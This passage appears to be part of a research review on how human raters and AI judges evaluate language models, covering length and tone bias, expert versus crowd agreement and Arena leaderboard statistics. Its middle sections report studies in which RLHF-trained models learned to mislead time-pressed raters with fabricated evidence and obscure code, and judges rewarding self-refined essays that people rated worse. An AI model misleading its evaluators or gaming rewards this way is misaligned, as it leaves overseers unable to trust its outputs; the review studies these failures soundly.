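In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how length and accuracy affect human judgments. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions. Some versions were correct and others had factual or language errors, and each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. Crowdworkers judged 5,280 comparisons. Twenty annotators with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of them. The results are given as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

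| Version | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. One of the erroneous answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The long answers led by 55 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 58% against the short ones. The experts preferred the short correct answers, and the long erroneous ones had an expected score of 31%.

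The experts noticed errors better than the crowd did, but their ratings don't show that they cared less about length. On average across the six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered the rating by about 90 points among the crowd and 150 among the experts. Major factual errors lowered it by about 50 points among the crowd and 230 among the experts. Wu and Aji, however, describe the experts as the judges least biased toward length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. That measure and the ratings can give different results because careless verdicts pull all of the crowd's ratings toward the average. Each version also appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, so an expert rating could easily be off by 50 points or more.

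Short answers may deserve some of the penalty they received, since 50 words can hold less useful advice than 100. But this doesn't justify the crowd's failure to penalize errors. Even when Wu and Aji asked separately about accuracy, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955.

### Confident and complex wording

Tone is harder to measure than length, and it can affect whether raters notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or technical language. Crowdworkers evaluated 1,500 of the resulting answers. One group scored overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the wording was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

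Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Complexity had no significant effect on the crowdworkers' estimates, although the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers.

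Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. That figure alone is weak evidence of bias, because good answers may sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, though the same researchers designed the experiment. The instruction to answer cautiously raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and the main comparison excludes refusals, so the remaining cautious answers may not be typical.

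Asking raters detailed questions does not necessarily stop their general impression from affecting their answers. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. In the same experiment, factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

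Some evidence suggests that optimization increases assertiveness. Llama 2 13B was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Cohere's Command 52B was fine-tuned on preference scores. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

### People compared with AI judges

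AI judges also tend to choose longer answers, but studies disagree about whether they do so more than people. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected three human verdicts and one from GPT-4 on each of 21,690 comparisons in ten Indian languages. Both people and GPT-4 slightly preferred the longer answer, and the preference was a little stronger in people. It generally grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers were partly gibberish.

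*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the AI judges chose the longer answer more often than people did (64.9% against 60.2%). For overall quality, the two groups chose the longer answer almost equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the AI judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

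Hindi is the only language in which both studies tested human raters. In Hindi, *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators favored longer answers slightly more than the AI judges did, as in *PARIKSHA*. But this difference disappears without three weak AI judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. Also, only one annotator judged each pair, so differences between languages could partly be differences between individual annotators.

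Neither study varied the length of answers while holding their content fixed, so the longer answers may often have been better. The results still suggest that people are a somewhat better check than AI judges when lengths differ greatly, and that neither is neutral.

### How a policy can win both checks

A reward model can learn a preference for length from the people who label its training data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 public preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. It also used ten reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. A reward model can even exaggerate the preference it learns. Stiennon and colleagues found that when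 an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, their reward model preferred the edited version less often than people did.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how this preference affects optimization by training language models with PPO on three kinds of task. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with human preference labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They sorted answers into narrow bands of length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT came from increases within bands, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which made the lengths overlap more.

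Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons with the starting model on the three tasks, while policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Simulated annotators judged the comparisons, and they may also favor longer answers.

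Longer answers did not always win, though. Choosing the longest of eight drafts from the starting WebGPT model produced answers that averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Answers from the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

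The WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little besides a preference for longer answers. When the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Some mitigations, such as ODIN (covered in a later section), try to separate length from the rest of the reward.

A simple model shows what a shared preference does to a human check. Let $q$ be the optimized policy's advantage in content over the starting model, and let $\ell$ be the number of times its answers have doubled in length. On the Bradley-Terry scale,

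$$\text{human log-odds} = q + b_H\,\ell, \qquad \text{reward gap} = q + b_R\,\ell$$

where $b_H$ and $b_R$ are the bonuses that people and the reward model give for each doubling. If content gets worse, $q$ is negative, but people still prefer the policy to its starting point as long as the loss is smaller than $b_H\,\ell$.

In this invented training run, $b_H$ is 0.6 and $b_R$ is 1.0, and all win rates are against the starting model.

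| Training step | Length relative to start | Proxy score | Win rate on content alone | Recorded human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 57% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 55% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 45% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 1.08 | 38% | 61% |

From step 1,000 onward, the proxy score rises and the human win rate stays between 60% and 63%, but the policy's content gets worse, and by step 3,000 it is worse than the starting model's. Researchers relying on the score and win rate would reasonably report that the policy had improved on its starting model and had not declined. With the assumed length bonus, people choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time when it is twice as long as the other. That is not extreme, since Wu and Aji's crowd ratings imply 67% for correct answers of 100 and 50 words, although part of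 that may reflect the extra content.

The same preference for longer answers can make a successful mitigation look like a failure. Suppose a mitigated policy reaches step 4,000 with a content advantage of 0.2 over the starting model and no increase in length. On content alone, it would beat the unmitigated policy in 67% of comparisons, but human raters would choose it in only 44% because the unmitigated policy's answers are three times as long.

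### Whether longer answers deserve to win

The obvious objection is that longer answers may be better. A lawyer may want the edge cases covered, and a careful explanation takes more words than a bare conclusion. Stiennon and colleagues make a similar point about summaries, where the right length depends on how much the reader values coverage over brevity. The human bonus for length can therefore be written as

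$$b_H = u + v$$

where $v$ is the value of the useful content that comes with each doubling and $u$ is the undue part. The length bias that matters here is $u$, but verdicts on ordinary answers reveal only the sum.

Blatantly padding an answer does not always make judges prefer it. When Hu and colleagues repeated the same GPT-4 answer three times, a GPT-4 judge preferred the single copy. That test did not use a human judge, but the result fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that simply choosing the longest draft often did little good. Judges are more likely to give undue credit to text that looks informative.

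Researchers have three main ways to separate length from other differences. Regression adjustment costs the least because it uses judgments they have already collected. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether people would prefer a policy's summary to the human-written one, based on the policy and the ratio of the two lengths. They then calculated how often people would prefer each policy's summary if the two summaries were equally long. For their largest model trained on human feedback, the adjustment lowered the win rate by about 5 points, to about 65%. Differences in length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

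The method works only if the data include enough variation in length that is unrelated to quality. Stiennon and colleagues limited the human-written summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens, which kept the lengths fairly close. The original *JUDGMENTBENCH* comparisons would be nearly useless for this regression because the better answer was almost always the longer one. An estimate at equal lengths would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the length effect.

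Comparing answers of similar length does not require this assumption. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each test answer with a reference from its own range. This shows whether an answer is better than another of similar length, but not whether that length was suitable. A 900-word reply to a yes-or-no question could beat another 900-word reply and still waste the reader's time. The method also changes which reference an answer is compared with, and a reference written to a word limit may be cramped or padded.

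Length inversion, as in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, can provide evidence when the longer answers in the original data are also the better ones, because it shows that rewriting an answer to be longer changes the verdict. But the rewriting may add good content as well as words, so this method also measures a mixture of $u$ and $v$. Estimating $u$ alone would require adding text that is known to be worthless but does not look worthless.

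### When a correction hides a gain

Removing the effect of length can also erase a real improvement. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 805 questions under each of three instructions: be concise; be detailed; and be detailed, relevant and logical. Twenty-five people who worked with language models compared the answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, and then with references of matching length. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The researchers also calculated the length-controlled win rate used on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which uses regression to adjust an AI judge's verdicts for length.

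| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, unadjusted | People, length-matched | GPT-4 as judge, unadjusted | GPT-4 as judge, length-matched | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 70.2% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

People preferred the answers in the last row by a wide margin, and a smaller advantage remained at matched lengths. However, the length-controlled win rate of 49.4% suggests no improvement. The choice of judge cannot explain this difference, because GPT-4's own judgments gave a win rate of 57.8% at matched lengths. Some of the gap may come from the different reference answers the two methods used. Still, a researcher who saw only the length-controlled figure would have dismissed an instruction that produced better answers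 than others of similar length.

Correcting for length can remove too much, even when the length effect is estimated perfectly. Suppose a policy's answers double in length and it has no other advantage. The extra text is worth 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and raters add 0.3 of undue credit. The recorded win rate is 67%, but it would be 60% if raters credited only the useful content. Adjusting to equal length removes the credit for both, giving a win rate of 50%.

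When a policy's answers have become longer, its unadjusted win rate can serve as a rough upper limit on how often its answers are actually better, and its length-adjusted win rate as a rough lower limit. This holds if the extra text is at least somewhat useful on average, raters give it too much credit, and the adjustment is accurate. If the extra text makes answers worse, even the adjusted win rate is too high. Researchers who want to show that a policy did not decline could also ask an earlier checkpoint for answers as long as the late checkpoint's. If people prefer the earlier checkpoint's longer answers, the late checkpoint's human win rate was probably partly due to length.

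## Checks against experts and known answers

Comparing answers of similar length addresses one known bias. Measuring how often raters are wrong for any reason requires comparing their judgments with a more reliable standard. Some researchers have asked experts to judge the same answers again, and a few have used tasks with known correct answers.

### Voters, annotators and careful checking

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, tested visitors' votes on their own website by having graduate students at Berkeley rejudge a sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The paper calls these students experts, but their main advantage was the care they took. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked the models' claims with a search engine.

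| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Visitors agree with each expert | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap between visitors and experts mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The battles against Llama fit that explanation, but in the battles against GPT-3.5, the second expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the first expert. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer.

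The visitors picked the right winner overall but understated its lead. Against Llama, their preference margin was 18% smaller than the experts' average, and against GPT-3.5 it was 27% smaller. The earlier sample-size formula implies that a study with these visitors would need about 1.5 to 1.9 times as many judgments as one with the experts.

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. Leaving ties aside, a visitor who chose it 81% of the time and an expert who chose it 89% of the time would agree on about 75% of battles by chance. They actually agreed on 72.8%. Two checkpoints from the same training run are usually much closer in quality than these models were, so the Arena check can't show that voters would rank such checkpoints correctly.

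A study at the Chinese company Baichuan is closer to that case, because one model wrote both answers in each pair. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave the same 209 pairs to trained internal annotators and to people hired from the general public. Each group could prefer either answer or call them equal. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the other quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other called the two equal.

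When both groups named a winner, they chose the same one about 92% of the time, which is reassuring for a win rate that excludes ties. But the public's extra or missing ties could still skew that rate if they tended to favor one kind of answer, and the paper does not report whether they did.

### What experts notice

Expertise seems to help most when errors are easy to miss, like the factual errors that Wu and Aji's crowdworkers let pass. Experts can also judge an answer on several distinct criteria, while other people give one general impression.

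The clearest example comes from SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts with a background in summarization research and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts' median rating with the crowd's median and with the ratings of two AI judges. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column is the average agreement between each expert and the median of the other two.

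| Criterion | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The crowd's ratings of coherence and relevance were almost unrelated to the experts'. Yet the crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly better than the experts did in their first round, with an alpha of 0.49 against 0.41, so a researcher choosing between the groups by initial agreement would have chosen the crowd. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings.

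The crowdworkers apparently agreed on something other than the four criteria they were asked to rate. Their scores on the criteria moved together so much that they came close to giving one overall score four times. The average alpha between criteria was 0.45 for the crowdworkers and 0.05 for the experts.

The negative figures need careful interpretation because alpha falls when raters use different parts of the scale, and the experts gave 86% of summaries a median of 5 for fluency. A rater who scored every summary two points lower than the experts did would have a poor alpha but rank the summaries in the same order. Pairwise comparisons depend only on the order, so they might show a smaller gap between the crowd and the experts.

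Judgments of empathy show a similar gap. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers answered up to nine questions from four rating schemes about each conversation. Across all 21 questions, median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between pairs of experts, but only 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating.

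Crowdworkers also tended to err in one direction, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one dataset, the experts judged some replies to be dismissive of the other person's feelings. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the feelings or showed understanding. Neither training crowdworkers for an hour nor averaging their ratings brought them up to the experts' level of agreement.

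For some purposes, though, the crowd may have been the better judge. In one dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because crowdworkers and support-seekers both rated generously. It is also possible that experts trained in a theory of good support value different things from people who need support.

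Whether expert raters are better depends on what the model is supposed to do. If a policy has learned to state false medical advice confidently, a physician's verdict should count for more than a typical user's, but an expert may be worse than an ordinary user at judging whether people feel understood by a chatbot.

### When experts disagree

Experts judging professional work can be about as inconsistent as trained non-specialists. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had experienced professionals compare AI-produced work with a human professional's on tasks from their own occupations. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, almost the same rate as Stiennon and colleagues' contractors. Physicians who graded health answers for OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) also disagreed often enough that an AI grader could agree with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH*,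 as the previous section showed, often changed their preference when the weaker answer became the longer one.

Some of this disagreement comes from vague instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science papers. The three PhD students labeled 100 texts for each task without discussing difficult cases. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. For one task, they then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases and relabeled the same texts, and alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Familiarity with the texts may have helped, but agreement also rose for most of the recent language models they tested, which had no memory of the first round.

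These were yes-or-no questions about a text, and judging which of two answers is better usually involves more considerations. But Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in ratings of empathy. The experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77), which they could point to in the text, but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29), which they had to infer.

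Better instructions may not help if experts can't fully explain their own standards. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small language model to reproduce the scores nine experts gave business proposals. Without examples, the model matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's only 2%. They then adjusted the model with information about each expert's background. Adding that expert's own description of the scoring criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine.

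One explanation is that the experts relied on tacit knowledge. Another is that their descriptions, which they wrote after scoring, were rationalizations. An 8-billion-parameter model may also have used long instructions badly. The evidence that the experts differed widely is stronger than the evidence that they relied on tacit knowledge.

Experts are most clearly worth their cost in a test of a mitigation when the possible decline in quality involves checkable errors. Suppose a late checkpoint writes more smoothly but makes more factual mistakes. Crowdworkers may miss the decline entirely, while experts who look up the claims should find it. If the late checkpoint instead differs in tone, three experts may only provide three more opinions, and a larger sample of intended users would be more informative.

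### Raters who grow less accurate during training

The studies above measured raters on ordinary model outputs. Optimization might also make raters less accurate, because a policy rewarded for convincing answers may learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing human verdicts with known answers before and after reinforcement learning.

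The first task used reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters saw the question, the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training round. People who had read the passages without a time limit supplied the correct answers.

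In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

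The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For reading comprehension, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters.

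| Task and training reward | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

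The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three settings, but a developer who relied on the raters would have reported an improvement each time.

Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on reading questions from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more plausible fabricated evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

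Each evaluation covered 250 questions, but the figures for wrong outputs come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, probably about 100 in each setting. If the judgments are treated as independent, approval of wrong outputs rose by about 3.5 standard errors in the first reading setting and 2.7 in programming. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading settings (*p* = 0.003 in each). In programming, they rose for nine of ten raters, but the evidence is weaker because there were so few raters (*p* = 0.049).

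The reading task was also unusually hard to judge. A 5,000-token passage takes around 15 minutes to read, so raters had time to search it but not read it. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, which may be partly because Wen and colleagues counted unsure raters as rejecting the answer. They did not test raters with more time or greater skill.

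Raters also saw one output at a time. In a pairwise comparison, a second answer with a different conclusion might alert them to a mistake, so error rates could be lower.

### Why rising error is worse than constant error

The earlier formula for rater error assumed that raters were equally likely to make a mistake whichever model wrote the better answer. To see what happens otherwise, let $w$ be the share of pairs on which a late checkpoint's answer really is better than an early one's. Raters miss its advantage on those pairs with probability $e_1$, and on the remaining pairs they wrongly choose it with probability $e_2$. The late checkpoint's recorded win rate is

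$$w(1-e_1) + (1-w)\,e_2$$

If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are equal and below one half, the recorded win rate still favors the better checkpoint. If $e_2$ rises during training, the recorded win rate can cross 50%. In this hypothetical run, $e_1$ stays at 25%, and raters compare each later checkpoint with the one at step 1,000.

| Training step | True win rate | Recorded, if $e_2$ stays at 25% | $e_2$, if it rises | Recorded, if $e_2$ rises |
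|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48% | 49% | 30% | 52% |
| 3,000 | 45% | 47.5% | 35% | 53% |
| 4,000 | 42% | 46% | 40% | 55% |

Raters see about half of the real decline if their error stays constant. If their error rises, they see a steady improvement instead, and a larger sample would not correct this. The 15-point rise assumed here is smaller than the 18- to 24-point increases in approval of wrong outputs that Wen and colleagues measured.

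Approval ratings have the same weakness. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and raters approve 80% of those. If approval of wrong programs rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, as it did in the experiment, the share of correct programs could fall to about 21% without lowering overall approval.

Rising error also undermines the usual quality checks. Many projects test raters on questions with known answers before hiring them, or mix them in with the real ones. If those questions use ordinary text, raters can pass every check and still miss errors in the late checkpoint's answers. A better test would use known errors from each checkpoint being compared. For open-ended answers, researchers would need experts to find those errors first.

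### The dispute over the training runs

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its result. They argue that the bugs made training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task well. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

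Chandna and colleagues describe their own evidence as only partial, but argue that the bugs alone cast doubt on the paper's conclusions. They sent their first results to the paper's author in late 2024 and more in June 2025, and published in December. They do not dismiss the general concern about incentives to mislead, but they object that the paper's experiments provide little evidence of how often standard training produces this behavior.

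In the original paper, the reading model may not have received the passage, which a developer would normally provide. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and the answer options as the model's input. If so, the model could not look up the answer, and its main way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. This would help explain why training raised approval but not accuracy.

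Wen and colleagues' main defense is a control experiment. They trained the models again with a reward for correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. They take this as evidence that their training code worked and that the flawed rewards caused the problem. The control makes a general failure of the code less likely, but it doesn't show that the flawed rewards resembled those a developer would use, which is the point in dispute.

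The criticism mainly concerns how the models came to write misleading answers, and applies less to the human measurements. Regardless of how the models were trained, people judged their outputs less accurately than those of the original models and approved more of their mistakes. Even if the training was unusually prone to reward hacking, the experiment is still a fair example of a problem that human raters are supposed to catch, and these raters missed it.

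The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its title makes. When raters are under time pressure and the tasks are hard to check, their ratings can rise while a badly trained policy gets no better. The experiment doesn't show how common this is, and the one corrected run suggests it may be less common than the original results imply.

### AI judges as substitutes

If crowdworkers are often wrong and experts are expensive, a developer might use a language model instead. Comparisons with experts give fairly favorable evidence for this. In the Arena check, GPT-4 agreed with the individual experts on 76 to 81% of battles, about as often as the visitors did. Kumar and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, well above the crowd's 0.33. That is also slightly above the experts' agreement with each other, but the comparison favors the AI because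 they compared Gemini with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than the individual ratings they used to compare experts with each other.

In the political science tasks, recent models agreed with the PhD students about as well as the students agreed among themselves, while 165 crowdworkers agreed with the students less. Nakamura and colleagues therefore argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence when people and models disagree. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other.

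The Baichuan study is only an apparent exception. Yan and colleagues report that their AI annotators, based mainly on GPT-4, matched the trained group 64% of the time, compared with a 70% match between the two human groups. But the 64% comes from 85 pairs that staff had picked with a focus on cases where the human groups disagreed. On those pairs, GPT-4 sided with the trained group more often than with the public, matching the external annotators only 44% of the time.

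High agreement with people can also be a misleading test of a judge. Suppose there are 100 pairs with a known better answer, and human raters get 25 of them wrong, 15 because they prefer the longer answer. A perfect judge would agree with the raters on 75 pairs. A judge that made the same 15 length mistakes and no others would agree with them on 90. A developer who chose between the judges by their agreement with the human labels would pick the worse one.

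Even with expert labels, the measure of agreement can mislead. On fluency, a judge that gave every SummEval summary a 5 would have matched the experts' median rating 86% of the time. Gemma 3 matched it on 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, because both scored too harshly, but their scores ranked the summaries in somewhat the same order as the experts. Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the expert ratings from the judges' internal activations, and agreement on fluency rose from below zero to between 0.55 and 0.60. The activations evidently contained information that the judges' scores did not convey, though extracting it took more than a thousand expert-rated summaries.

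A more serious concern for overoptimization is that the judge may share the weaknesses of the system being optimized. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this without any training. One copy of a language model revised an essay over several rounds, and another copy scored each draft and gave feedback. The judge's scores kept rising, but human scores of the same essays leveled off or fell. The size of the gap depended on the model and on how much of the earlier conversation the two copies shared.

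In that experiment, the writer revised its essays in response to the judge, so it could tailor them to the judge's preferences. A separate judge should be safer, but the AlpacaFarm experiments showed that even a judge that agrees well with people on individual pairs can miss a decline that people notice.

Developers can combine the two instead of choosing. An AI judge compares answers to a very large number of prompts, and experts compare a random sample of $n$ of them. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the expert prefers the late checkpoint on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $J_i$ be the AI judge's verdict in the same form. The estimated expert win rate is

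$$\hat w = \bar Y_n + \rho\,\big(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_n\big)$$

where $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar J_n$ are averages over the sample, $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's average over all prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. If the judge favors long answers, it does so in both $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar J_n$, so the bias cancels. Nakamura and colleagues use a related correction to estimate how many texts in a large collection are ambiguous.

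The saving depends on how often the judge agrees with the experts. For two checkpoints of similar quality, $\rho$ is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one, and the number of expert judgments needed is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. Detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 expert judgments without an AI judge, about 700 with a judge that agrees with the experts 79% of the time, and about 380 with one that agrees 90% of the time. At the 66% agreement reported in *GDPval*, it would still take about 940. The sample must also come from the checkpoints under test, because a correction measured on ordinary answers would miss any new mistakes the judge makes on optimized ones.

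## Evidence from public leaderboards and released models

Expert judgments are scarce, but ordinary users supply millions of opinions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had cast more than 5 million votes by May 2026, and OpenAI can test an update on a small share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Sampling noise matters much less at that scale, so the other problems with human judgments are easier to see.

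### How votes become ratings

The site began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project, became the company LMArena in 2025, and changed its name to Arena in January 2026. Visitors who prefer neither answer can vote for a tie or for "both are bad", and the models' names appear only after the vote.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once and gives each model a rating. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 10-point lead means a win rate of only 51.4%. Arena can compare the ratings of two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of other matchups connects them. This assumes that preferences are consistent, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C.

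If a model receives $n$ decisive votes against evenly matched opponents with precisely known ratings, its rating has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. At that minimum, the 95% interval is about ±21 points, or ±3 percentage points of win rate. With 10,000 votes, it narrows to ±7 points, or ±1 percentage point. Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's rank together with the range of ranks these intervals allow.

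A leaderboard's order can also depend on the ranking method. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared four methods and found that they could give different results on the same votes.

### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. They used historical datasets that Arena had released, not the live leaderboard. For comparison, they ran the same test on basketball results.

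| Dataset | Removals that changed first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these affect ratings unusually strongly because, in a Bradley-Terry fit, a vote's effect on a model's rating is proportional to $y-p$, where $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $p$ is the predicted probability of winning. If a model is predicted to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a loss lowers its rating 19 times as much as a win raises it.

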